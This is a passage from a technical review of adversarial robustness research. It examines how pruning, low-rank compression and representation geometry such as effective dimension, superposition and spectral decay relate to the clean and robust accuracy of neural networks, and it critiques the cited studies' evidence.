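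These benefits may not carry over to attacks, because wrong labels affect what a classifier learns, while an attacker changes the input after training and chooses the most harmful direction. The sparse autoencoder version would also need careful testing. Its encoder keeps only the *K* largest entries, so its output can jump when one entry replaces another among them, as with k-winners-take-all. Because of these jumps, testing with an ordinary gradient attack could overestimate its robustness.

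## Do pruning and low-rank compression help or harm robustness?

Pruning and low-rank compression can help or harm robustness, depending on which weights they remove and how large the remaining weights become. Removing scattered weights from a robust network usually lowers its robust accuracy by a few points, unless very few weights are left. Concentrating a layer's weights in a few units or directions makes the network easier to attack, even after adversarial training.

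Pruning sets a network's least important connections to zero. Engineers usually then train the network further to recover lost accuracy. Low-rank compression replaces a layer's weight matrix with a product of thinner matrices, so the layer's output depends on only a few directions of its input. Both methods are used to save memory and computation.

### The early case for sparse weights

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, argued that moderate pruning makes deep networks more robust, but too much pruning makes them less robust. They started with linear classifiers, where pruning helped against L-infinity attacks but not L2 attacks. In a classifier for the digits 1 and 7, the average L2 change needed to alter the answer fell slightly after the first round of pruning, from 2.010 to 2.001.

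For deep networks, they expected a benefit against both kinds of attack. Their argument uses the Lipschitz constant *L*, the most that the network can stretch a small change to its input. They proved that if connections disappear at random, the expected value of *L* satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[L] \leq c\,(1 - \eta)$$

Here *c* depends on the weights before the deletion, and η grows with the share of connections deleted.

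This theorem has little bearing on real networks. In the proof, η comes from the chance that deletion leaves every unit in the last hidden layer inactive, so the network gives the same answer to every input. If a unit has 300 active inputs and each connection has a 90% chance of deletion, it loses all of them with a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion, and this would have to happen to every unit in the layer. The theorem also assumes that the surviving weights stay fixed, but retraining can enlarge them.

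The experiments are better evidence. Guo and colleagues pruned the smallest weights in several rounds, retraining after each. They used two small networks on MNIST, and a VGG-style network and a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. Robustness to both kinds of attack rose up to some level of sparsity and then dropped, sometimes before clean accuracy did. They also tested two ready-made networks with almost all weights removed:

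| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy under one-step attack | Average L2 change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 (fully connected) | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 (fully connected) | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 (convolutional) | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 (convolutional) | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

Pruning made the convolutional network worse on both measures but improved the fully connected one under the one-step attack. The L-infinity tests used only one-step attacks and a randomized variant, not PGD, so the gains there may partly reflect weak attacks. The L2 tests included a stronger iterative attack.

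### Pruning combined with adversarial training

Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, surveyed 26 methods for pruning a network while preserving its robustness. Only nine of the original papers used AutoAttack, though some of the methods are older than AutoAttack. Piras and colleagues used it to re-test the methods that had usable code, at the usual budget of 8/255. The table shows robust accuracy for three methods that start from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, remove individual weights, and then continue adversarial training.

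| Method | Before pruning | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
| HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| RADMM | 44.42% | 43.68% | 42.56% | 37.21% |

None of these pruned networks is more robust than the network it came from, but some others are. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, HARP raised a ResNet-18's robustness from 42.08% to 45.95% while removing 95% of its weights. But the pruned network also had extra adversarial training, which could account for the gain.

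HARP's results barely change between 90% and 99% sparsity, probably because it learns how much to prune from each layer. At 99% sparsity, removing the smallest weights left 30.04% robust accuracy, but varying the sparsity between layers with a rule that takes little compute raised this to 36.98%. Of the three leading methods, HARP was the most robust against small adversarial changes to the input, and HYDRA against large ones.

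Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, attribute part of the robustness lost in pruning to an unstable choice of weights. Many pruning methods give each weight an importance score and keep the weights with the highest scores. This selection is unstable if the training loss changes sharply with the scores. They report that training for a loss that is flatter with respect to the scores improves robustness.

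In a small study on MNIST, *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026) found that pruning had almost no effect on robustness. The study adversarially trained a network with three convolutional layers, pruned it and retrained it. Accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3 was 91.2% without pruning, 92.3% with 60% of the weights removed and 89.6% with 80% removed. These differences are small given the standard deviation of about one point across five runs.

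They also set random weights to zero without retraining, to imitate hardware faults. This is much closer to the random deletion in Guo and colleagues' theorem than ordinary pruning is. In the unpruned network, faults in 40% of the weights reduced accuracy under PGD to 60.5% on average, with a standard deviation of about 30 points. With faults in 80%, accuracy was close to chance. A smaller upper limit on stretching is of little use if the network also stops recognizing the images.

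### Concentrating a layer in a few directions

Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied how a layer's weights are distributed rather than how many are zero. Each row of the weight matrix *W* holds the incoming weights of one unit. A layer is neuron-compressible if a few rows hold most of the total absolute weight, so that removing the other units has little effect.

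A layer is spectrally compressible if a few singular values of its weight matrix make up most of their sum, so a low-rank matrix can approximate it well. Every matrix maps some set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, and its singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ are the factors by which it stretches them.

Barsbey and colleagues describe both properties with two numbers. If we keep the *k* largest values, *r* is the share of the total that we lose, and β is how far the *k*-th value falls below the largest:

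$$r = \frac{\sum_{i>k} \sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i}, \qquad \sigma_k = (1-\beta)\,\sigma_1$$

For neuron compressibility, the L1 norms of the rows replace the singular values. In the paper's example, the lists (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1) both lose 14% of their sum if we keep only the two largest values, but β is 0.8 for the first and 0 for the second.

To see why concentration matters, compare two matrices of the same overall size:

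$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1.41 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Their singular values are (1, 1) and (1.41, 0). The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is 1.41 for both. If an attacker adds a change of L2 length 1 to the input, *A* turns it into a change of length 1, whatever its direction. *B* turns the change (1, 0) into one of length 1.41 and removes the change (0, 1). For a random direction, the average squared length after the layer is 1 for both matrices, so *B* is no more sensitive than *A* to random noise on average. But an attacker can choose the direction (1, 0), which *B* amplifies.

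A matrix's operator norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change to its input. For L2 changes, it equals the largest singular value. For L-infinity changes, it equals the largest L1 norm of any row, because an attacker can match the sign of every weight in that row. The table compares *A* and *B* with two other matrices that have the same Frobenius norm.

| Rows of the matrix | Weights that are zero | L2 operator norm | L-infinity operator norm |
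|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) | none | 1 | 1.41 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | half | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1), (0, 0) | half | 1.41 | 2 |
| (1.41, 0), (0, 0) | three quarters | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The two matrices in the middle are equally sparse, but the one with all its nonzero weights in one row can amplify an L-infinity change twice as much as the other. The share of zero weights therefore doesn't determine a layer's sensitivity.

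### The bound

Barsbey and colleagues derive an upper limit on the operator norm from *k*, *r* and β. For spectral compressibility, the *k* largest singular values add up to a share 1 − *r* of the total. Each of them is at least $(1-\beta)\sigma_1$, so

$$k(1-\beta)\,\sigma_1 \leq (1-r) \sum_i \sigma_i$$

With *h* singular values, their sum is at most $\sqrt{h}$ times the square root of the sum of their squares, which is the Frobenius norm. This gives

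$$\|W\|_2 = \sigma_1 \leq \frac{1-r}{1-\beta} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{h}}{k} \, \|W\|_F$$

The limit rises when fewer directions dominate (smaller *k*) or when they are more unequal (larger β). It also separates the structure of the weights from their scale, $\|W\|_F$. The limit for neuron compressibility has a similar form, with an extra term that shrinks when the weights within each row are sparse.

But a higher upper bound doesn't prove that the norm is higher. For *B*, with *k* = 1, the bound is 2, although the true norm is 1.41. A lower bound supports the argument better. If only *k* singular values are nonzero, the largest must be at least $\|W\|_F/\sqrt{k}$. A layer with a Frobenius norm of 10 can have 100 singular values of 1, but if only four are nonzero, the largest is at least 5.

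The limit for a whole network is the product of its layers' limits, corrected for how well the sensitive directions of neighbouring layers line up. For example, if the layer after *B* responds only to the second coordinate, the attack has no effect.

A larger operator norm is not always harmful, because the layer may also move the classes further apart. Suppose the two classes are at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). After *A*, a linear classifier can use both coordinates, and an attacker needs an L2 change of 0.71 to reach the boundary. After *B*, only the first coordinate is left, and the attacker needs only 0.5. But if the classes are at (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), the attacker needs 0.5 after either *A* or *B*. *B* stretches the attack and the gap between the classes equally, so it does harm only when the coordinate it discards helps separate the classes. The bound doesn't include this gap, so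 the case that compressibility harms real networks depends mostly on experiments.

### Tests on compressible networks

Barsbey and colleagues first trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST. They penalized the sum of the layer's singular values to make it spectrally compressible, while keeping its Frobenius norm fixed. As the penalty increased, the network tolerated more pruning, but its accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks also aligned more closely with the layer's dominant directions and changed the representation more relative to its size. Both results fit the proposed mechanism.

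They then trained larger networks: a fully connected one and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-101-2 on SVHN, and a VGG16 on CIFAR-100. They increased neuron compressibility with group lasso, a penalty that pushes whole rows towards zero, and spectral compressibility with low-rank layers. For the convolutional networks, they changed the row penalty so that merely shrinking all the weights would not reduce it.

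In every network, accuracy under attack fell as compressibility rose. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the ratio of robust to clean accuracy also fell, so the decline wasn't just a general loss of accuracy. The attack was Auto-PGD, which is part of AutoAttack. For networks without adversarial training, Barsbey and colleagues used a quarter of the usual attack budgets, 2/255 for L-infinity and 0.125 for L2, so that differences would be visible. They show the results as curves, without exact figures.

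Adversarial training raised robustness overall but did not remove the effect. After ten epochs of fine-tuning on attacked images, a highly compressible ResNet-18 had a worse trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than an ordinary one, whatever share of the images was attacked. Adversarial training from the start gave almost the same pattern as ordinary training.

The weakness also carried over to a new task. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of neuron compressibility, then trained a new linear classifier on each for CIFAR-10. The more compressible the original network, the less robust it was on the new task. This experiment tested reusing a network's layers, so it doesn't show that attacks transfer from one network to another.

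Compressibility also made fully connected networks more vulnerable to universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network on many images. For comparison, Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with larger weights but no added compressibility. These networks were also less robust to ordinary attacks, but not to universal perturbations. We would expect this if a compressible network has the same few sensitive directions for all images. But Barsbey and colleagues computed the universal perturbations with a method based on one-step attacks, so a stronger method might also have found some that fool the networks with larger weights.

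### Why the results differ

Guo and colleagues removed individual weights, while Barsbey and colleagues concentrated weight in whole rows (neuron compressibility) or a few singular directions (spectral compressibility). The two kinds of sparsity can even work against each other. In a test on MNIST, Barsbey and colleagues added a penalty that pushes individual weights towards zero. The penalty compensated for the harm from neuron compressibility under L-infinity attacks, but not for the harm from spectral compressibility under L2 attacks. Similarly, in the four small matrices, spreading zeros within the rows can lower the L-infinity norm but need not lower the L2 norm.

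The re-tests by Piras and colleagues also suggest a difference between pruning individual weights and pruning whole filters. With 90% of the weights removed from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, HARP had 45.40% robust accuracy when it removed individual weights and 41.59% when it removed whole filters. RADMM had 43.68% and 37.30%. Another method, TwinRep, did slightly better when it removed filters. Removing filters also limits what a network can compute, so the difference may not come from larger operator norms.

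Smaller weights could explain why a little sparsity sometimes helps robustness. The standard group lasso both shrinks the weights and concentrates them. When Barsbey and colleagues used it on ResNet-18, robustness first rose slightly and then fell. They attribute the rise to smaller weights and the fall to compressibility. Strong weight decay made vision transformers use fewer dimensions in Stevinson and colleagues' experiment, and it could have the same two opposing effects.

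Deleting a weight can increase a layer's L2 operator norm, even without retraining. For example, replacing the −1 with 0 in the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) raises the norm from 1.41 to 1.62, because the deleted weight had partly cancelled the others. Retraining can increase the norm further by making the remaining weights larger.

### Keeping the remaining directions even

*Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues, 2023) reports that the condition number grows in low-rank networks. A layer's condition number is the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest nonzero one. For example, a layer with singular values 1.4 and 0.2 has a condition number of 7. If the attack lies in the direction of the larger value and the evidence for a class in the direction of the smaller, the layer multiplies the attack by 1.4 and the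 evidence by 0.2, so the attack becomes seven times larger relative to the evidence.

In a LeNet-5 trained on MNIST with 80% of its parameters removed, the condition numbers of the layers rose dramatically during low-rank training, but they rose only moderately in the full network. Savostianova and colleagues think the largest singular values grow to make up for the missing parameters. They therefore keep all the nonzero singular values of a layer in a narrow band. If these stay between 0.9 and 1.1, the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest, can't exceed about 1.22. They report that networks trained this way match or exceed the robust accuracy of the full networks.

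Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, use the condition number to explain why pruning helps at first and then harms. In their account, moderate sparsity lowers the limit on the Lipschitz constant, while extreme sparsity leaves rows or columns empty and makes the condition number very large. They support this with the inequality

$$\frac{L}{2\|W\|} \leq \kappa(W)$$

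where κ is the condition number. They conclude that κ must rise as pruning makes $\|W\|$ smaller. But *L* usually gets smaller too, so the left side need not grow. Halving every weight in a linear layer, for example, halves both *L* and $\|W\|$ and leaves κ unchanged.

The two papers also define the condition number differently. Savostianova and colleagues ignore the lost direction, so the matrix *B* has a condition number of 1 by their definition, but an infinite one by Feng and colleagues', which counts that direction. A low value by the first definition shows that the matrix scales the remaining directions by similar amounts, but not that enough of them remain. Feng and colleagues penalize both the size of the weights and the condition number during training, and report better robustness in heavily pruned networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

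Barsbey and colleagues tried a similar idea on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. During training, they penalized differences between the norms of the largest 5% of filters in each layer, which lowers β. When pruning, they removed the same share of total filter norm from every layer, rather than the same proportion of filters. The network then kept much more of its clean and robust accuracy as pruning increased.

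These changes reduce the damage from compression but may not eliminate it. In a separate comparison that did not use them, a network trained to be compressible never matched the clean or robust accuracy of an ordinary network before pruning, but it did considerably better than the ordinary one under heavy filter pruning.

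## Does the geometry predict accuracy?

Some geometric measures correlate with accuracy on clean data, but the correlation is positive on some tasks and negative on others, and simpler measures often predict accuracy about as well. In one theory of language models, overlapping features lower a network's loss because they let a layer of fixed width represent more. If overlap also helps attackers, it would improve performance on clean inputs but make the network less robust. Robust networks do tend to be less accurate on clean inputs, but this could have other causes.

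### Counting the dimensions in use

A layer of 512 units can have almost all its variation in a handful of directions. The effective dimension estimates how many directions carry most of it. If the variances along the principal components are $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$, the usual estimate is the participation ratio:

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

For variances (1, 1, 1, 1), the ratio is 16/4 = 4. For (4, 0, 0, 0), it is 16/16 = 1, although the total variance is the same. Less uneven variances give values in between, such as 2.67 for (2, 1, 1, 0). *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the ratio as a softer version of a matrix's rank.

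Effective dimension measures how many directions a layer uses, which can be smaller than the number of features it stores. For example, five features arranged in a pentagon have an effective dimension of at most 2 because they lie in a plane. Even a layer with a high effective dimension may store more features than it has directions.

### Effective dimension in image classifiers

*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) compared 52 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from 13 architecture families, with accuracies from 58.1% to 85.8%. Networks with a higher effective dimension in their final representation tended to be more accurate, with a partial correlation of 0.75 after controlling for the number of parameters. To compute this, Yadav predicted both accuracy and effective dimension from the logarithm of the parameter count,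 then correlated the two sets of prediction errors.

The figure of 0.75 comes from measuring the geometry on CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet images, the correlations were somewhat weaker:

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | After controlling for parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Output effective dimension | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Total compression | −0.65 | −0.71 |
| Depth of the network | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Total compression is the logarithm of the ratio of the last layer's effective dimension to the first layer's. Depth, which is not a geometric measure, predicts accuracy better than output effective dimension before the correction for parameters, and nearly as well after it.

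A correlation across architectures shows that a measure can help rank existing networks, but not that raising a network's effective dimension would make it more accurate, because the networks also differ in design and training. For example, every ConvNeXt and Swin network in the sample is more accurate than every VGG network, and whatever made these newer designs more accurate may also have changed their geometry. Because networks from the same family resemble each other, the 52 networks provide less independent evidence than the reported p-value of under $10^{-10}$ suggests.

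Yadav found the same trend in 11 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but the opposite trend in models fine-tuned to classify text. Neural collapse might explain the reversal. In a fully collapsed network with *C* equally common classes, the only variance left is between the class means. This variance is spread evenly over *C* − 1 directions, so the effective dimension is *C* − 1.

| Task | Classes | *C* − 1 | Least accurate network | Most accurate network |
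|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 2 | 1 | 83.5%, dimension 4.43 | 95.3%, dimension 1.27 |
| MNLI (logical relation between sentences) | 3 | 2 | 65.5%, dimension 5.21 | 81.8%, dimension 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 9 | 84.0%, dimension 1.9 | 95.3%, dimension 4.2 |

In each case, the more accurate network has the dimension closer to *C* − 1, which is the lower of the two when there are few classes and the higher when there are many. Another of Yadav's experiments fits this pattern. Ten evenly spaced classes need exactly nine dimensions, and keeping only the nine largest principal components of three CIFAR-10 networks changed their accuracy by less than 0.2 points, while keeping only eight lowered it by 2.1 to 3.2 points.

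This explanation is untested, and one result counts against it. The ResNet-18 in that experiment had an effective dimension of 9.8 and 86.8% accuracy, while the ResNet-18 among the 11 networks had a dimension of 4.1 and 94.4% accuracy, so Yadav's values may not be comparable between experiments.

Yadav also claims to show that geometry affects accuracy causally. Adding noise to the final representation of a ResNet-18 raised its effective dimension from 9.8 to about 229 and lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points. But noise corrupts the information the classifier needs as well as spreading variance over all units, so the higher dimension may not have caused the errors. Across ImageNet networks, higher effective dimension instead goes with higher accuracy. For 15 larger language models, Yadav reports a correlation of 0.69 between compression and output effective dimension. This doesn't replicate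 the result for image classifiers, because one of these quantities is computed from the other and Yadav didn't measure the models' accuracy.

Other research connects *lower* dimension with better accuracy. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) describes 2019 work by Ansuini and colleagues, who found that networks with a lower intrinsic dimension in their final layer had higher test accuracy. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports a relationship in the same direction.

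These results may not contradict Yadav's, because intrinsic dimension is a different quantity. It is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the data. Points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, since one angle locates each point, but an effective dimension of 2, since they vary equally in two directions. A network could therefore spread its classes over many directions while keeping the data on a low-dimensional, curved surface. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why this would help, since a fixed number of examples covers a surface more densely when its dimension is low.

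### Images from new classes

The relationship between geometry and accuracy changes again when a network has to handle classes it was not trained on. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates and weight decay, and all the networks reached similar accuracy. They then froze the networks and trained a new linear classifier on each network's representations of CIFAR-100 images.

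Networks did worse on the new classes if their representations of each original class spread over fewer directions. This held whether the spread was measured by each class's participation ratio or by a related measure that gives more weight to the images that matter most for separating classes. Activation sparsity predicted accuracy only weakly and inconsistently.

A narrow spread within each class makes the original classes easier to separate but can discard information that another task needs. If a network maps every dog to nearly the same point, no classifier trained on that representation can distinguish the breeds. Yadav's measure can't detect this loss because it pools all classes. A fully collapsed network still has an overall effective dimension of *C* − 1, even though there is no variation within its classes.

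Chou and colleagues also tested their measures on pairs of pretrained ImageNet networks. The networks in each pair had the same architecture, but one had newer weights that were more accurate on ImageNet. In the paper's table, which covers 14 architectures and nine other datasets, the geometric measures correctly predicted the better set of weights in 92 of 126 cases, or 73%.

However, the measures favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 cases, or 67%, so geometry added little to that rule. Eight of the architectures belong to one family, RegNet. For the two largest vision transformers, only 5 of 18 predictions were correct.

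### Corrupted and newly collected images

Chou and colleagues found that accuracy on clean test images best predicted accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the classes stay the same. The link between accuracy and the spread within classes did not carry over to these images.

Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, looked for geometric measures that do predict accuracy under such shifts. They saved a ResNet-18 at many points during its training on CIFAR-10. For each saved version, they built a graph for every class, linking two images if each was among the other's nearest neighbours in the representation. They then computed two measures:

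- The torsion proxy is the logarithm of the product of the nonzero eigenvalues of the graph's normalized Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the images are linked. It is higher when there are more ways to connect all the images without forming a loop.
- Ollivier–Ricci curvature compares the neighbourhoods of two linked images. If the images are 1 apart and shifting one neighbourhood onto the other takes an average move of 0.6, the curvature of that link is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

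Versions with lower torsion and higher curvature were more accurate on shifted data, with rank correlations of −0.88 for torsion and 0.68 for curvature. Accuracy correlated more strongly with two simpler measures, the average length of the representations (−0.91) and their anisotropy (0.93), which is the extent to which they favour some directions over others.

The main problem is that all the versions in such a comparison come from one training run. A network gets better at most things as it trains, so any quantity that changes steadily during training will correlate with accuracy. When Hazratian and Zia used torsion to choose a version, they got epoch 199, apparently the last one saved, which was also the most accurate on shifted data at 89.75%. Taking the last version would have worked equally well. Using curvature alone, they got epoch 60, with 71.25% accuracy.

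They did show that the correlations disappear or reverse when labels or features are shuffled, so the measures depend on real structure in the representation. It is unclear whether that structure adds any predictive information beyond clean accuracy, which was the best predictor in Chou and colleagues' test on corrupted images. None of these shifts involves an attacker, so these results provide little evidence about adversarial robustness.

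### Overlap and the loss of language models

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) make the most developed argument that overlap helps performance. They wanted to explain why the loss of language models falls so regularly as the models grow. "Robust" in the title means that this pattern holds for many distributions of feature frequency, and does not refer to adversarial robustness.

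They used a variant of Elhage and colleagues' toy model in which some features are more common than others, and adjusted weight decay to control how many features the network stored. With little superposition, a layer of width *m* stores roughly the *m* most common features and ignores the rest, so the loss comes from the ignored features. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^{1.2}$, the loss should fall as $1/m^{0.2}$, so doubling the width cuts the loss by only 13%.

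With strong superposition, the network stores all the features, and most of the loss comes from interference, which grows with the square of the overlap between directions. If *n* directions of length one share *m* dimensions, the largest squared overlap can't be smaller than

$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)} \approx \frac{1}{m} \quad \text{when } n \gg m$$

With 50,000 directions, this limit is 0.00098 for a width of 1,000 and 0.00048 for a width of 2,000. The trained toy networks came close to it for their most common features. Doubling the width therefore roughly halves the loss, though the loss can fall faster if the feature frequencies are very uneven. At the same width, toy networks with more superposition had a lower loss.

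Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as a feature and used its row in the final weight matrix as its direction. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/*m*. They fitted the loss with

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha}} + L_0$$

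where $L_0$ is the part that doesn't depend on model size. The fitted exponent α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. For Chinchilla, another family of language models, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results.

The match is good, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Random directions in *m* dimensions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/*m*, so the measured overlaps don't show that the models learned an efficient arrangement. Wider models are also usually deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss arises in the transformer layers. They suggest that this part may fall at a similar rate, so the fit can't separate it from the loss due to width.

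A better test would compare language models of the same width that differ only in superposition. Shi and colleagues define the benefit of superposition similarly, by comparing a representation with the best one of the same width without overlap. Liu and colleagues varied superposition at a fixed width only in the toy model.

They suggest that encouraging superposition could let smaller models match larger ones, and that weight decay works against this. In their toy model, strong weight decay makes the network drop features, which reduces overlap. But in Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformers, it increased overlap because the networks used fewer dimensions for the same number of classes. Weight decay can therefore reduce or increase overlap, depending on whether it mainly removes features or dimensions.

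### Overlap and the cost of robustness

Packing features more tightly and widening a layer both lower the loss in these toy models, but they have opposite effects on robustness. When feature directions are evenly spread, the squared error that an attacker can cause in one output grows with the ratio of features to dimensions. Widening a layer that stores a fixed set of features lowers this ratio, so it helps both on clean inputs and under attack. Packing more features into the same width raises the ratio, so the goals of low loss on clean inputs and robustness conflict when width is limited. For example, if a layer of 100 units goes from 100 features at right angles to 1,000 evenly spread ones, the possible squared error grows tenfold.

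Gorton and Lewis conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable if superposition is a primary cause of adversarial examples. Superposition lets a network simulate a much larger one, and becoming robust would mean losing part of that advantage.

Robust networks are less accurate than standard networks on clean inputs. On the RobustBench rankings, the gap is largest on CIFAR-100, at 17.5 points on average. This might be because more classes require more features, though a harder task could widen the gap for other reasons. In toy models, adversarial training also reduces the number of stored features. But in the late layers of ResNet-18, Bereska and colleagues found that it increased the number of effective features up to fourfold, which doesn't fit the idea that robust networks are less accurate because they represent fewer features.

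The trade-off can also arise without any overlap, from the useful but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues describe. Suppose a network has 100 weak features, each with an average of 0.3 in the direction of the correct class and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the network classifies by their mean, it is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.5 moves the average to −0.2, which reduces accuracy to about 2%. A single feature that is right 90% of the time and that the attacker can't change would give 90% accuracy with or without the attack. A network trained against this attack should rely on that feature and lose almost 10 points of clean accuracy, even if each of the 101 features has its own dimension.

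The two explanations can also be combined. If Elimadi is right that superposition falls because the network drops fragile features, then losing those features causes the drop in accuracy, and the reduced overlap is a side effect.

A shortage of data could also contribute to the trade-off, since robust learning seems to need more training images than ordinary learning. The trade-off may not be inevitable. In the setting Allen-Zhu and Li studied, a network can be robust and fit the clean data equally well, but ordinary training doesn't find that solution.

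Varying the width of the layers would help to tell these explanations apart. If robust networks lose accuracy because they have too few dimensions to keep their features separate, the accuracy gap between robust and standard networks should shrink as layers get wider. The gap should persist at any width if the cause is instead that the most predictive features are fragile. A shrinking gap would not be conclusive, since wider networks might also learn robust features more easily, but a constant gap would be strong evidence that superposition isn't the main reason for the trade-off.

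## Can geometry tell a robust network from a fragile one?

No geometric measure has been shown to predict robust accuracy for networks other than the ones used to find it. Some measures differ between robust and ordinary networks of the same architecture, but they are much less reliable for comparing networks with different architectures. Measures based on clean images may not reflect the changes an attacker would make. Using attacked images instead makes the result depend on how strong the attack is.

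A geometric test for robustness would be useful because strong attacks take a lot of computation and can fail without anyone noticing. The properties in earlier sections don't provide one. Adversarial training raises the number of effective features in some networks and lowers it in others, neural collapse occurs in both robust and fragile networks, and researchers have compared effective dimension mostly with clean accuracy rather than robustness.

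### How quickly the variance falls

One candidate comes from neuroscience. In 2019, Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice that were looking at photographs. They computed the variance of the activity along each principal component and sorted the variances from largest to smallest. The *n*-th variance was roughly proportional to 1/*n*. More generally, if the *n*-th variance is proportional to

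$$\lambda_n \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

then a larger exponent α means that the variance falls faster and that fewer directions hold most of it.

*On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (Nassar, Sokol and colleagues, 2020) describes the theory that Stringer and colleagues built on this finding. If a representation has infinitely many units and the inputs vary in *d* dimensions, the representation can be smooth only if its variances fall faster than $n^{-(1 + 2/d)}$. If they fall more slowly, a tiny change to the input can cause an arbitrarily large change in the representation.

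The simplest case is an input that moves around a circle, so that an angle θ describes it completely and *d* = 1. Suppose the *k*-th pair of coordinates in the representation is

$$\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,(\cos k\theta, \; \sin k\theta)$$

This pair goes around *k* times while the input goes around once, so a small turn Δθ moves it by $\sqrt{\lambda_k}\, k\, \Delta\theta$. The squared movement of the whole representation is

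$$(\Delta\theta)^2 \sum_k k^2 \lambda_k$$

If $\lambda_k = 1/k^2$, every pair adds 1 to the sum, so the sum is 100 for 100 pairs and 10,000 for 10,000 pairs, even though the total variance stays below 1.65. If $\lambda_k = 1/k^4$, the sum also stays below 1.65. The boundary between bounded and unbounded sums is at an exponent of 3, which agrees with the formula for *d* = 1.

The threshold falls as the number of input dimensions *d* grows, from 2 for *d* = 2 to 1.2 for *d* = 10 and 1.02 for *d* = 100. Photographs presumably vary in many dimensions, so their threshold should be close to 1, about the value measured in the mouse neurons. Stringer and colleagues conjectured that this spectrum balances representing as much detail as possible with staying insensitive to small changes.

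The theory gives a necessary condition for smoothness, not a test of robustness. In a network of finite width, the sum is always finite, so nothing abrupt happens when the exponent crosses the threshold. A steep spectrum doesn't guarantee robustness either. The narrow spikes in Alqithami's example don't change the representations of the data, and therefore don't change any of the variances.

### Networks forced to follow a spectrum

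Nassar and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with a penalty that pulled the variances of the principal components, from the tenth onwards, towards a 1/*n* curve. In a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, the penalty clearly raised accuracy against attacks by the fast gradient sign method and by PGD with 40 steps, even though the network had not been trained on attacked images. Nassar and colleagues say the results are far from the state of the art.

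It isn't clear that the theory explains this gain. According to the theory, the problem is variance spread over too many directions, but the network with the penalty needed many more directions than the ordinary one to account for 90% of its variance.

In a deeper, fully connected network with three hidden layers, penalizing deviations from a 1/*n* spectrum in the last hidden layer alone did not improve robustness, but penalizing them in all three layers did. In a convolutional network, penalizing the last layer alone improved robustness.

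Nassar and colleagues also tried the opposite of a steep spectrum by whitening the second hidden layer, which means rescaling its principal components to have equal variance. If a direction has a standard deviation of 0.01, whitening stretches it a hundredfold, along with any change an attacker makes in that direction. The whitened network was less robust, and imposing a 1/*n* spectrum on the next layer did not help. A network can therefore have the recommended spectrum in its last hidden layer and still be very fragile.

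For comparison, Nassar and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which directly measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the input. These networks were more robust than those with the spectral penalty, and their variances did not follow 1/*n*. They conclude that robust networks don't need this spectrum.

All of these experiments used handwritten digits. The paper's NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) objected that they should have included natural images, because the spectrum of natural images is materially different from that of digits.

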